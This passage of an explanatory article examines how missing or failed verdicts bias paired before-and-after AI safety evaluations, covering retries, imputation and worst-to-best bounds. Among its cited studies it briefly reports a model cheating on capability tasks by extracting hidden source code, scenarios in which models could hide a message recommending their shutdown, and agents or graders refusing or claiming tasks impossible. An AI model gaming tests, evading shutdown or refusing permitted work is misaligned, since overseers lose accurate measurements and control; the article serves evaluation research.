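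*Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) sets two conditions for ignoring the cause of missing data in calculations of this type. The missing data must be missing at random, and the observed data must be "observed at random", which roughly means that the pattern of gaps does not depend on the observed values. Case B fails the second condition because the gaps depend on the before verdict.

Data are *missing not at random* when the probability that a value is missing depends on the value itself. For example, a grader model's provider might block requests that contain dangerous answers, so the runs that lose their verdicts are the unsafe ones. If that happened in case A, the true improvement is 12 points and the complete-pair estimate is twice that, but an evaluator could not detect the error from the complete pairs alone.

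Safety refusals can be hard to classify as one kind of missing data. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) simulated all three kinds to test a method for estimating models' abilities from incomplete tables of right and wrong answers. They classified safety refusals, along with slow connections and rate limits, as missing "completely at random" because they regarded all of these as external failures. But they also gave test items that trigger a model's safety mechanisms as an example of data missing "not at random", which they simulated by deleting every wrong answer on some of the items. The second classification is much more plausible for a safety evaluation, since refusals depend on what the prompt asks for.

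Even random failures can remove more runs with one verdict than with the other. *Propensity Inference* raises the possibility that every call to a model is equally likely to fail while longer runs tend to have different outcomes. Suppose that 1% of calls fail and that any failure ends the run. A run in which the agent refuses a harmful task after two calls would end without a verdict 2% of the time, while a run in which the agent needs 40 calls to complete the task would do so 33% of the time. The missing runs would then be mostly unsafe ones.

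Evaluators can test whether verdicts are missing "completely at random" by comparing how often they are missing in each group. The survey-simulation study did this for non-response, using a chi-square test and Cramér's V, a measure that runs from 0 (no difference) to 1 (a strong difference). In the safety-filter example, 10 of the 82 prompts that were unsafe before lack an after verdict (12%), compared with 4 of the 112 that were safe (4%). Cramér's V is 0.16, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time, which is fairly good evidence against "completely at random". The test can't distinguish between the other two kinds of missingness, because that would require the missing verdicts.

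*What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) found that statisticians have used the term inconsistently. Evaluators would do better to state what they think the chance of a missing verdict depended on, such as the prompt's topic or the before verdict, than to say only that verdicts were "missing at random".

### When the change itself causes missing verdicts

In cases A and B, every before run has a verdict but 20 after runs do not, which suggests that the change caused the gaps. If so, whether a run gets a verdict is a result of the change, as the unsafe rate is. Statisticians call this a *post-treatment variable*. As a rule of thumb, *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) advises against conditioning on one, for instance by keeping only the cases where it has a certain value. The textbook's example is survival. If a treatment saves weak patients who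 would otherwise have died, its survivors will include more weak patients than the control group's, so comparing only the survivors understates the treatment's benefit.

A safety filter can produce the opposite distortion. If it leaves runs on the most dangerous prompts without verdicts, the remaining "after" runs cover milder prompts than the "before" runs, a mismatch that giving both versions the same items was meant to prevent.

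*Post-treatment problems* (2025) explains the mechanism using a community policing programme. Some communities assigned to the programme never implement it, so researchers may want to look only at those that do. But implementation depends on both the assignment and hidden features of the community that also affect crime. Keeping only the communities that implemented the programme links the assignment to those hidden features, so crime rates can differ between the groups for reasons other than the programme. In a safety evaluation, the change being tested corresponds to the assignment, having a verdict corresponds to implementation, and the danger of the prompt corresponds to the hidden feature.

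The distortion can create an improvement out of nothing. *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (2026) notes that, under these conditions, treatment and outcome will generally be associated even if the treatment affects nobody's outcome. Suppose that a change has no effect on what the model writes, but causes a quarter of unsafe runs to lose their verdicts. The model answers 80 of 200 prompts unsafely each time. Because its answers vary, only 60 prompts are unsafe both times, while 20 are unsafe only before and another 20 only after. The change removes 20 of the 80 unsafe after verdicts, 15 of them from the 60 prompts and 5 from the 20:

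| | Unsafe before | Unsafe after | Score change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs, if every verdict were known | 80/200 (40.0%) | 80/200 (40.0%) | 0.0 points |
| Each side separately | 80/200 (40.0%) | 60/180 (33.3%) | 6.7 points |
| Complete pairs only | 65/180 (36.1%) | 60/180 (33.3%) | 2.8 points |

Pairing removes more than half of the false improvement, because dropping a prompt from the after side also drops it from the before side. If the model always gave the same answer to the same prompt, every pair would have D = 0 and the complete-pair estimate would be correct. The 2.8 points come from prompts on which the model's answer varies. So the more repeatable the model's behaviour is, the more pairing protects against this error, while one-sided dropping does not protect against it at all. This is the main argument for complete pairs, even though in case A the one-sided figure fell within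 the possible range and the complete-pair estimate did not.

Bellibatlu and colleagues treat refusals by grader models as a post-treatment variable, because rewording the instructions can change whether a grader answers. In a task that used medical texts, one grader declined about a quarter of the items, while others declined none. They argue that keeping only the answered items selects on a result of the rewording, so they also report how often a grader refused under exactly one of the two versions of the instructions.

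For the safety filter, 18 pairs lost exactly one verdict, with 14 missing the after verdict and 4 missing the before verdict. If the filter had no influence on missing verdicts, the two should be equally likely to be lost, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. The evaluators should probably assume that the filter causes some of the gaps. If the same prompts had instead lost both verdicts, the complete pairs would give a fair comparison for all the prompts that can be graded, but no information about the others.

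Keeping only the cases that meet a condition on one side of a comparison can also mislead, even when no verdict is missing. The main measure in *JudgeSense* is a grader's agreement across two wordings minus its agreement with itself on identical wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues interpret this measure only where self-agreement is at least 90%, and they acknowledge that this filter is not neutral. Removing it lowers the average loss of agreement from 18.1 to 15.8 points on one task and raises it from 3.4 to 3.9 on another. A safety team would make a similar mistake, with a larger effect, if it kept only the prompts that were unsafe before the change. In the example where the change does nothing, 80 prompts were unsafe before and 60 of those were unsafe after, so the unsafe rate would appear to fall from 100% to 75%.

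Some missing verdicts have no true value to recover. Medical statisticians face this problem with outcomes "truncated by death", which *Causal Inference* (2017) lists among the standard examples of post-treatment problems. A patient who has died has no quality of life to measure. Likewise, if a filter blocks a request before it reaches the model, there is no answer to judge as safe or unsafe. The error formula doesn't apply to such a pair because D doesn't exist for it. If the evaluation instead judges the whole system and counts the block as safe, every prompt has an outcome.

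## Evidence on how often runs fail and whether failures follow the outcome

The error from dropping incomplete pairs depends on how many there are and how much their results would have differed from those of the complete pairs. Published studies often give a failure rate but seldom show what the failed runs would have produced. Most of the evidence on this comes from tests of coding, reading or text grading. These tests show how failures can become related to outcomes, but not how large the effect is in safety tests. *Propensity Inference*, a large safety evaluation, is the main exception, and it argued that its failures were unrelated to outcomes.

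### Crashes from resource limits

Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests how well AI agents carry out programming tasks in a working computer environment. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment that began when the company's scores did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of faults in the containers, the sealed-off environments in which the agents work. Anthropic's system shut down a container as soon as it exceeded the resources recommended for its task, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run. The company then ran one Claude model on the same tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit:

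| Resource limit | Errored runs | Score compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | about 2 points higher (within noise) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Anthropic concluded that most of the runs that crashed under strict enforcement would have failed anyway, because the agents were typically still exploring when they hit the limit and were not on the way to a correct solution. This conclusion rests mainly on what Anthropic saw in the runs, since the scores alone are weak support for it. Tripling the limit saved 3.7% of runs from crashing, and the score rose by about 2 points, which would mean that roughly half of the rescued runs succeeded. The uncertainty is also wide enough that none or all of them could have succeeded.

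When memory was raised above three times the recommended amount, errors fell by only 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. At least 2.4 points of that gain must have come from runs that had previously finished without crashing, because the extra memory let agents use approaches that had not worked before. A resource limit can therefore change a run's verdict without making it go missing, so the error rate understates the limit's effect. The effect also varies between tests. On SWE-bench, another coding benchmark, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

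Whether a run crashes can depend on what the agent does. In one task, some models began by installing a large set of Python packages and ran out of memory before writing any code. Others wrote the mathematics from scratch, which needed much less memory. A change to a model could therefore affect which runs crash by changing the model's approach.

Suppose a safety test asks an agent to carry out a harmful task, and most of the runs that crash would have failed at it. Failure is the safe outcome, so dropping the crashed runs makes the agent look more dangerous than it is. If new safety training makes the agent refuse before it uses enough memory to crash, most of the crashes will be in the runs from before the training. Dropping them would exaggerate the improvement.

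### Runs that use up their budget

Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, gave fifteen models long lists of short texts and asked which of two labels applied to more of them. The study was not a safety evaluation, but its token limits affected which runs produced answers. Most models had a single budget of 20,000 tokens for reasoning and answering, and runs that used it all on reasoning gave no answer. Qwen3.6-Plus had 20 of its tokens set aside for the answer, so it had to answer even when its reasoning was cut short. Its results therefore include runs that would have been missing for models with a single budget.

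Qwen3.6-Plus used up its reasoning budget in 14% of runs. It was right in 56.4% of those runs, 78.4% of the others, and 75.2% overall. Dropping the runs that used up the budget would therefore have overstated accuracy by about 3 points, as the error formula predicts (14% of a 22-point gap). The design implies 270 runs per model, so about 39 used up the budget. With that many, a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, although the runs shared many of the same texts and were not fully independent.

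A forced answer may differ from the one the model would have given with more time. With two labels to choose from, 56.4% is not much better than guessing. Chen and colleagues also gave a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a larger budget:

| Token budget | Runs without a valid answer | Accuracy among valid answers | Accuracy over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 33.7% | 75.5% | 50.0% |
| 100,000 | 1.1% | 74.2% | 73.3% |

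If the runs that finished under the smaller budget did equally well under the larger one, the recovered runs were right about 71% of the time, close to the 75.5% for the runs that had already finished. Dropping a third of this model's runs therefore overstated its accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, while dropping 14% of the other model's runs would have overstated its accuracy by 3. The failure rate alone therefore doesn't show how large the bias is. Counting this model's missing answers as wrong would have produced a much larger error, putting its accuracy at 50%.

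Failure rates differed widely between models. MiniMax M2.7 gave no valid answer in 95.2% of runs, mostly because it ran out of tokens, while Grok 4.1 Fast always gave one. The study mainly compared different orders of the same texts, and no order consistently produced more failures than the others. Failures are less likely to be balanced in a before-and-after comparison if the change makes the model reason at greater length, because more of the after runs will hit the token limit.

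### Refusals and blocks

The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* summarises a review of 6,390 transcripts from tests of hacking ability. Agents built on nine models attempted 71 tasks, which works out at ten attempts per agent on each task. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and another set off the provider's policy detector in 30%. In capability tests like these, a low pass rate may look reassuring, but it does not show why an agent failed.

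A blocked run usually cannot succeed, so counting it as a failure creates a link between blocks and outcomes. Suppose a provider blocked 30% of an agent's attempts and the agent solved 35% of all attempts, none of them blocked. The agent then solved half of its unblocked attempts, but its pass rate without the provider's detector could be higher or lower than 50%. A detector that reacts to working attacks would mostly stop runs that were close to success, while one that reacts to the wording of the task would block some tasks regardless of the agent's skill.

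The review also found problems that produced no error. Several agents often gave up on difficult tasks, and about 30% of their messages suggested that the task was impossible with the information provided. Two agents used a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required one in every turn. The AI Security Institute therefore recommends that evaluators systematically review transcripts as well as report pass rates.

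### Graders that return no verdict

Graders can also cause missing verdicts, and their failure rates vary as widely as those of the models under test. *JudgeSense*, the benchmark that tests graders with reworded instructions, covered 25 graders and four tasks. In the medical task, graders chose which of two passages from a COVID-19 collection was more relevant to a query. A Claude Sonnet model declined about a quarter of these items and gave unreadable output for another 22.4%, so almost half had no verdict. Claude Opus 4.7 declined 5.1%, and the other 23 graders, including a Claude Haiku model, declined none. No grader declined any items on the other three tasks.

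These refusals depended on both the grader and the topic. A safety evaluation that includes prompts about dangerous biology could lose many verdicts with one grader and none with another, and the lost verdicts would be on a topic that matters a great deal to the evaluation.

Another result suggests that whether a verdict is missing can depend on what it would have been. Bellibatlu and colleagues showed graders two answers and asked which one people preferred. Every pair appeared in both orders, so a sound grader should choose the first answer about half the time. The median grader did so in 50.4% of cases, but the Claude Sonnet model did so in only 4.5%. The researchers attribute this low rate to unreadable replies, which made up 43% of that grader's output on the task. If they are right, most of the unreadable replies probably favored the first answer. The evidence is limited because the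 grader had completed only 44 of 260 planned comparisons when the team's API credit ran out. But a safety grader could have the same fault if, for example, its "unsafe" verdicts came with long explanations that the scoring code could not read.

A missing label can also cause other labels to be assigned to the wrong items. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent items to a grader in batches of fifty, and one batch came back eight labels short. They rejected the whole batch and sent it again, because every label after the gap would have been matched to the wrong item.

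Missing labels can cause a large error even if they are unrelated to the outcome. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used 14 models to grade feedback on 366 faulty student programs. About 9.7% of the models' outputs had no label because of missing or mismatched fields. The researchers counted a piece of feedback as valid if at least eight of the 14 models labeled it valid. The resulting estimate of the share of valid feedback differed from the share based on human labels by up to 14.8 percentage points.

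The researchers then repaired the saved outputs, for instance by treating "incorrect" as "invalid" and by matching feedback to the right item even when the grader had copied it imperfectly. This reduced the share without a label to 3.5% and the largest error to 4.8 points. The original rule had in effect counted a missing vote as a vote against validity, which was usually wrong because human experts judged more than 90% of the feedback valid.

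Jain and colleagues also tried calling feedback invalid whenever at least four graders said so. Missing votes barely affected this rule, because a missing label counted as no objection. If a safety team called a run unsafe whenever four graders said so, however, each missing vote would make a "safe" verdict more likely.

### Broken answers that still receive a verdict

Sometimes a grader grades output that is too damaged to work, so no result appears to be missing. Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, repeated an evaluation of a small Qwen base model and two further-trained versions of it on 421 coding questions. A larger model graded the code by reading it, without running it.

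In the original run, about 0.4% of the answers from each version were empty or failed Python's syntax check. When Fetanat generated new answers on different hardware, the base model's rate stayed at 0.4%, but the rates for the two trained versions rose to 63.0% and 66.9%. Almost all the faulty answers examined from the second trained version had a stray or mismatched bracket. The training does not explain the rise, since the released versions were supposed to be the same ones that did well in the original run. The cause was left unresolved because the records were incomplete.

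The grader's score for the worse-affected version nevertheless fell by only 2.7 points, from 96.7% to 94.0%. One reason is that a question counted as solved if the grader approved any one of 32 attempts. Another is that the grader approved 60.6% of the answers with invalid code, compared with 83.4% of those that passed the syntax check. None of the 70,239 invalid answers in the new run passed when Fetanat ran the tests.

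In this case, failure followed the outcome completely, because code that cannot run cannot be correct. The choice of what to do with the invalid answers therefore determines the result. Fetanat's figures for single attempts in the new run imply these approval rates:

| Treatment of invalid code | Base model | Worse-affected version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the grader's verdict | 84.1% | 68.1% | 16.0 points |
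| Drop the answer | 84.3% | 83.4% | 0.9 points |
| Count the answer as a failure | 83.9% | 27.6% | 56.3 points |

Dropping the invalid answers makes the two versions look almost equal, although one produces unusable code two-thirds of the time. A safety evaluation might need a different rule, because anyone could delete a stray bracket from malicious code in seconds, and a grader would then be right to call that code unsafe. Under any rule, the share of invalid answers for each version would have shown that something had gone wrong. Fetanat recommends publishing that share next to every score from a grader that reads code without running it.

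### A safety evaluation with mostly external errors

*Propensity Inference* placed 23 models in 11 simulated workplace scenarios where a model could act against people's wishes, for example by hiding a message that recommended shutting it down. The study collected 628,653 samples and varied 12 features of the scenarios, such as whether someone was planning to replace the model. It was not a before-and-after comparison, but it has the same problem if the failed runs would have had different outcomes from the rest.

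Six percent of samples failed, and another 1% succeeded only on an automatic retry. The researchers worried that random faults might affect longer runs more often and that the model's own output could cause failures, for instance if an action crashed the environment.

They searched the error messages and traced over 95% of the failures to outside infrastructure, such as a fault in fetching a model's access key. From this and the bursts of errors, they concluded that failures usually came too early to depend on the model's behaviour.

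The argument that these failures did not depend on the outcome is convincing because of the particular faults and their timing. Fetching a key is part of setting up a run, and an outage that stops every new run affects safe and unsafe behaviour alike. An outside cause alone would not be enough, because an overloaded provider is also an outside cause, and a long run is more likely to encounter one than a short run. However, the researchers inferred the timing and did not report how many failed runs contained any model output, which would have tested the argument directly. They also did not report failure rates for each scenario feature.

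The argument leaves up to 5% of the failures unexplained, or about 0.3% of all samples. These would barely change the overall misbehaviour rate of 21%, but they could matter where misbehaviour was rare. In one email scenario, GPT-5 mini misbehaved in 3 of 1,202 samples, or about 0.25%. If another 0.3% of its samples had failed because the model misbehaved, its true rate would be more than twice the measured one.

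The study has a further protection that its researchers do not mention in this argument. They measured effects as odds ratios. The odds are the number of unsafe runs divided by the number of safe ones, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two conditions. Applied to a filter that reduces the unsafe rate from 40% to 20%, the two measures respond differently to lost runs:

| | Unsafe before | Unsafe after | Score change | Odds ratio |
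|---|---|---|---|---|
| No runs lost | 40/100 (40.0%) | 20/100 (20.0%) | 20.0 points | 2.67 |
| Half of the unsafe runs lost on both sides | 20/80 (25.0%) | 10/90 (11.1%) | 13.9 points | 2.67 |
| Half of the unsafe runs lost on the after side only | 40/100 (40.0%) | 10/90 (11.1%) | 28.9 points | 5.33 |

If failures remove the same share of unsafe runs in both conditions, the odds ratio is unchanged even though both unsafe rates are wrong. But the odds ratio can also be wrong if the change being tested affects which runs fail, as a new filter may well do.

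### Checking whether failures follow the outcome

Evaluators can turn the reasoning in *Propensity Inference* into a series of checks, adding the comparisons that its researchers did not report:

1. **Sort the failures by cause.** Faults in starting a run belong in one group. Faults that the model's output could trigger belong in another, such as a crashed sandbox, an overlong request or a grader's refusal.
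2. **See how far each failed run got.** If a run failed before the model wrote anything, the model's behaviour cannot have caused the failure. The logs should show this, so evaluators can count such runs.
3. **Look at when the failures happened.** In the safety-filter example, 16 of the 200 after runs lack a verdict. If 12 of them fell within 20 consecutive runs, where chance would put one or two, the likely cause would be an outage. It would be harmless only if the evaluators had shuffled the prompts.
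4. **Compare the length of safe and unsafe runs.** If unsafe runs are longer, random faults remove more of them.
5. **Compare failure rates between groups.** The relevant groups are the before and after sides, the topics of the prompts, and the prompts that were safe or unsafe before the change.
6. **Compare the verdicts of rescued runs with the rest.** Runs that failed once and succeeded on a retry show what some of the missing verdicts might have been. *Propensity Inference* had several thousand such runs, and comparing their outcomes with the others would have been a useful test.

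The first two checks can rule out a link between failure and outcome for the runs that pass them. The others can reveal a link but cannot prove there is none, especially in a small evaluation. Suppose the evaluators recovered all 16 missing "after" verdicts in the safety-filter example and found 4 unsafe runs, or 25%. That is close to the 20% among complete pairs, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 52%. Even if the missing runs came from a group with twice the usual unsafe rate, this check would probably not detect it.

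The safety-filter example fails the fifth check because its missing verdicts are spread unevenly between the before and after sides, and between prompts that were safe before and prompts that were unsafe. An outage might explain some of the missing verdicts, but the evaluators would need evidence from the logs before treating those as harmless. Inconclusive runs can never pass the second check, because the model had already finished its answer when the grader failed to reach a verdict.

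## Retrying, filling in and bounding missing verdicts

The safety-filter evaluation lacks 22 verdicts, 6 from the before runs and 16 from the after runs. Evaluators can try to recover them, assume values for them, or calculate how much they could change the result. Recovery is the best first step because it produces new evidence, but a careless retry can hide a bias without removing it.

### Retrying failed runs

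Inspect offers two ways to rerun a failed item. The `retry_on_error` setting repeats an errored run up to a chosen number of times and keeps the earlier error messages in the `error_retries` field. The `eval-retry` command takes a finished log, reruns only the failed items and writes a new log without overwriting the old one. In both cases, treating the new run as a fair replacement assumes that the failure had nothing to do with what the model would have done.

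UK AISI warns that this assumption can fail. If only certain inputs trigger a bug in an agent, Inspect will "re-roll" those inputs more often, which may give them a higher chance of success. Evaluators who use retries should therefore check whether the results of retried samples differ significantly from the rest.

The bias can remain even when every prompt ends up with a verdict. In the earlier example, a change had no effect on the model's answers but caused a quarter of unsafe runs to lose their verdicts. The figures in that example fit a test set in which 40 prompts always get an unsafe answer, 80 get one half of the time, and 80 never do. If the evaluators retry every after run without a verdict until it gets one, the 40 prompts that always get an unsafe answer all end up with the right verdict. On the 80 variable prompts, only an unsafe answer can trigger a retry, and the retry may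 produce a safe answer. Their unsafe rate therefore falls from 50% to about 43%, and the overall after rate falls from 40% to about 37%. This false improvement of 2.9 points is almost the same as the 2.8 points from dropping incomplete pairs, but the final table has no gaps to show that verdicts were missing.

The before and after runs need the same retry rule. Suppose an agent completes a harmful task in 30% of attempts, behaves safely in 50% and crashes in 20%, and the evaluators count crashes as safe. Without retries, its unsafe rate is 30%. If they retry every crash until the run finishes, the rate is 30/80, or 37.5%. A team that retried the before runs but not the after runs would report an improvement of 7.5 percentage points for a model that had not changed.

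A retry rule has to cover the conditions of the retry as well as the number of attempts. Making fewer simultaneous connections to an overloaded provider should not affect the model's behaviour, but giving extra memory only to the runs that crashed could, since Anthropic's container experiment found that agents with more memory succeeded at tasks they had previously failed. If the retries happen months later, the provider may have changed the model, so it is safer to rerun both sides of the affected pairs.

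Retries can also discard behaviour that evaluators wanted to count. Inspect applies `score_on_error` only after the last retry, so it doesn't score earlier failed attempts. An agent that crashed twice while carrying out a harmful task and refused on the third attempt would get a single safe verdict. Similarly, if evaluators treat provider blocks as errors and retry errors, each block would presumably lead to another attempt, and the test would then measure whether the filter ever lets an answer through.

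When the whole evaluation program crashes, some finished runs may not yet be in the log. Inspect keeps these runs in a temporary database for three days, so they don't need repeating. If the evaluators wait longer than that, a retry will generate new answers to the same prompts.

### Regrading stored answers

If the model finished its answer and only the grading failed, the evaluators should grade the saved answer again. A rerun would produce a different answer, which may be easier to grade. For example, a prompt might get a borderline answer half the time and a clear refusal otherwise. If the grader can't decide on the borderline answers, evaluators who rerun the model until they get a verdict will always record the prompt as safe.

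Regrading assumes that the grader's failure was unrelated to the verdict it would have given. This is reasonable for a network fault, and a second request will usually return a verdict. It is less reasonable for unreadable replies. If most of them are "unsafe" verdicts, asking again until a reply is readable will bias the results towards "safe". Fixing the parsing code and rerunning it on the saved replies avoids this bias, and Jain and colleagues recovered most of their missing labels this way.

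The grader will fail on some answers every time, and those need a second grader or a person. The second grader may be stricter than the first. In the safety-filter example, it would judge up to 16 after runs and only 6 before runs, so extra strictness would reduce the measured improvement. The evaluators can check for this by also giving the second grader a sample of answers that the first one graded, without revealing whether each came from a before run or an after run.

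### Filling in missing verdicts

Some verdicts will stay missing, and evaluators can assume a value for each. The simplest rules count every missing run as unsafe, every missing run as safe, or every incomplete pair as unchanged.

Counting missing runs as unsafe is cautious for a single unsafe rate, because it can only overstate the rate. In a before-and-after comparison, it is cautious only for the after runs, because a higher before rate makes the improvement look larger. Suppose the old version's server fails on 20 of the 200 prompts, and both versions would have handled those 20 safely. Counting the failures as unsafe creates 20 improved pairs and a false improvement of 10 percentage points.

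In the safety-filter example, counting all missing runs as unsafe gives an improvement of 17 points, and 3 of those points come from the six missing before runs. A team that wants a cautious estimate of the improvement should count missing before runs as safe and missing after runs as unsafe, which gives (82 − 54) / 200, or 14 points.

Counting missing runs as safe has the opposite problem, because a change scores better if it makes more of the after runs fail. In the example, this method gives 22 points.

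Counting incomplete pairs as unchanged sets D to 0 for all 20, which gives 36/200, or 18 points. This assumes that improvements and deteriorations cancel out among the missing pairs. The rule pulls every result towards zero, so it seems cautious when a team claims an improvement. It is much less suitable when a team wants to show that a change did no harm, as when Potraghloo and colleagues tested whether speeding up models weakened their refusals. If a change made every after run fail, the score change under this rule would be zero.

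Bellibatlu and colleagues faced a similar choice when they measured whether graders gave the same verdict under two wordings. They counted an unreadable reply as a disagreement because the grader had finished its answer, but removed pairs with a refusal because the grader had made no judgment. They decided against treating refusal as a third verdict, since a grader that refused everything would then seem perfectly consistent.

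All these rules treat guesses as observations. Filling in 20 zeros lowers the standard error in the safety-filter example from 3.8 to 3.4 points, although it adds no information about those prompts.

### Intention-to-treat and the ICH guideline

Under the *intention-to-treat* principle in clinical trials, researchers analyse all patients in the groups they were randomly assigned to, including those who stopped taking the drug. A safety evaluation that follows the principle keeps all 200 prompts in the analysis. The principle also requires researchers to keep collecting data on patients who stop treatment. For evaluators, this means doing the after run even when the before run failed, because a single verdict rules out one of the three possible values of D.

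Researchers who keep every patient in the analysis must still decide what to record for those whose treatment was interrupted. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which develops common technical standards for drug regulation, addresses this problem in its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), known as E9(R1). The guideline calls for defining an *estimand* before the trial, meaning a precise description of the effect researchers want to measure. The description has to cover *intercurrent events*, such as a patient switching drugs or dying, which occur after treatment begins and affect what an outcome means or whether it exists.

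ICH lists five strategies for such events. All five have an equivalent in safety evaluations:

| Strategy | In a clinical trial | In a paired safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the outcome whether or not the event occurred | Grade whatever the whole system returned, even if a substitute model wrote it |
| Hypothetical | Estimate the outcome if the event had not occurred | Estimate the verdict if the provider's own filter had been off |
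| Composite variable | Make the event part of the outcome, such as counting withdrawal because of side effects as failure | Count a block by the filter as safe |
| While on treatment | Use the outcome up to the event | Grade what an agent did before it reached the time limit |
| Principal stratum | Study only patients who would not have the event under either treatment | Study only prompts that would get a verdict both before and after |

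Each strategy answers a different question, so evaluators should choose one for each kind of interruption according to what they want to know. The hypothetical strategy suits a test of safety training. To apply it, evaluators can often switch off the provider's filter and rerun the prompt, an advantage over doctors, who cannot treat the same patient again from the beginning.

The principal stratum strategy usually requires strong assumptions in a trial because each patient normally receives only one treatment. Complete pairs come much closer to the group it describes because both versions of the model face every prompt, though the match is imperfect when the model's answers vary from run to run. This reasoning does not justify dropping missing runs from each side separately, which resembles comparing patients who had no interruption on the new drug with patients who had none on the old one.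 ICH calls that comparison "very difficult to justify" when it assumes that interruptions are unrelated to treatment.

ICH says in its training material that values missing because patients withdrew from a study or lost contact with it are limitations of the data, which the statistical analysis has to deal with, and not intercurrent events. Evaluators of AI models can usefully separate the two by asking whether the same thing would happen to users. They should choose a strategy in advance for blocks and time limits that are part of the finished product, while a full disk on their own computer produces missing data. Retrying a run is appropriate after the disk problem, but retrying every timeout until it disappears would make the test less like real use. ICH similarly warns about preventing interruptions that would occur in ordinary medical practice.

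Choosing a rule in advance also leaves less room to pick a convenient answer. In the safety-filter example, the rules give results from 14 to 22 points, so a team that chose afterwards could report whichever result it preferred.

### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026), which tests the abilities of AI models, published results under several rules when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The test measures a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that a model completes half of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested in the same set-up.

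| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

This was not a before-and-after comparison. METR knew what the model had done in the cheating runs, so they are closer to intercurrent events than to missing data. A model that cheats on a task may or may not be able to solve it honestly, so counting cheating as failure could understate its ability and counting it as success could overstate it. METR's standard rule gives the lowest of the three figures, which makes it a strict measure of legitimate success but the least cautious choice for someone worried about what the model could do.

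Discarding the runs left METR without any data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It instead used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

### Weighting and multiple imputation

Statisticians often estimate missing outcomes from similar cases. *Weighting* does this by counting each complete pair more heavily in groups that lost many pairs. In case B, the 20 prompts missing an after verdict were all unsafe before, so 60 of the 80 prompts in that group have complete pairs. Each of the 60 therefore counts as 80/60, or 1.33 pairs. The 40 improved pairs count as 53.3, the 6 worsened pairs still count as 6, and the score change is 47.3/200, or 23.7 points.

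This matches the figure calculated earlier for verdicts missing at random, because weighting makes the same assumption. That assumption fails if, among prompts with the same before verdict, verdicts are more likely to be missing for unsafe after runs than for safe ones. Weighting also fails when a group has no complete pairs left to weight. Discarding the cheating runs created this problem for METR's long tasks.

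The safety-filter example is missing some verdicts from before and some from after, so filling in averages is simpler. Each of the 10 prompts that were unsafe before and have no after verdict gets 45/72, the average D of the 72 complete pairs that were also unsafe before. The other pairs with one verdict get an average in the same way, and the two pairs with no verdict get the overall average of 0.2. The result is about 21.2 points.

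*Multiple imputation* accounts for the uncertainty in such guesses. The analyst creates perhaps 20 filled-in tables, each time drawing every missing verdict at random using probabilities estimated from similar pairs. The estimate is the average score change across the tables. Its variance is the average variance within the tables plus the variance between them, with a small correction for the limited number of tables. A full version also varies the estimated probabilities from one table to the next. The standard error then reflects the uncertainty from the missing verdicts, but only if the statistical model used to draw them is right.

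When filling in missing verdicts, the choice of similar cases matters more than the method. ICH suggests that researchers may estimate missing data for patients who stopped treatment from others who also stopped but stayed under observation. Evaluators can create such a group for runs that hit a time limit, since runs that finished on time may be a poor guide to them. If 16 "after" runs hit the limit, evaluators could let a random half continue and use those results to estimate the rest.

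### The worst-to-best range

The economist Charles Manski developed a method that calculates every result the missing data could have produced, given only the limits on each outcome, so no missing values have to be guessed. The lecture notes *Partial Identification* illustrate it with houses, some of which never go on sale. The calculation is done once as if all of those houses would have sold and once as if none would have. The gap between the two results equals the share of houses that never went on sale.

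A paired evaluation has two outcomes per prompt. As before, X and Y are 1 for an unsafe before or after run, and D = X − Y. If the after verdict is missing, Y could be 0 or 1, so D lies between X − 1 and X. If the before verdict is missing, D lies between −Y and 1 − Y. If both are missing, D lies between −1 and 1. Adding up the lowest possible values and then the highest gives the *worst-to-best range*. In the safety-filter example, the 20 incomplete pairs contribute:

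| Incomplete pairs | Number | Lowest total of D | Highest total of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unsafe, after missing | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Before safe, after missing | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Before missing, after unsafe | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Before missing, after safe | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both missing | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **20** | **−8** | **14** |

The complete pairs contribute 36, so the score change lies between 28/200 and 50/200, or between 14 and 25 points. Evaluators can get the same answer from four counts:

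lowest score change = (unsafe before − unsafe after − missing after) / number of items

highest score change = (unsafe before − unsafe after + missing before) / number of items

The cautious rule above gives the lowest value. Counting every missing run as unsafe gives 17 points and counting every one as safe gives 22, so a team that reported those two as its extremes would understate the uncertainty.

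The width of the range is the total number of missing verdicts divided by the number of items, which is 22/200, or 11 points. A pair missing both verdicts adds twice as much width as a pair missing one. In case A, where the 20 missing after verdicts all belong to prompts that were safe before, the range is 12 to 22 points, which excludes the complete-pair estimate of 24.4 points.

The range is valid if every missing run has a true verdict and the recorded verdicts are correct. It does not account for a grader that confidently mislabels answers.

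### Tipping points

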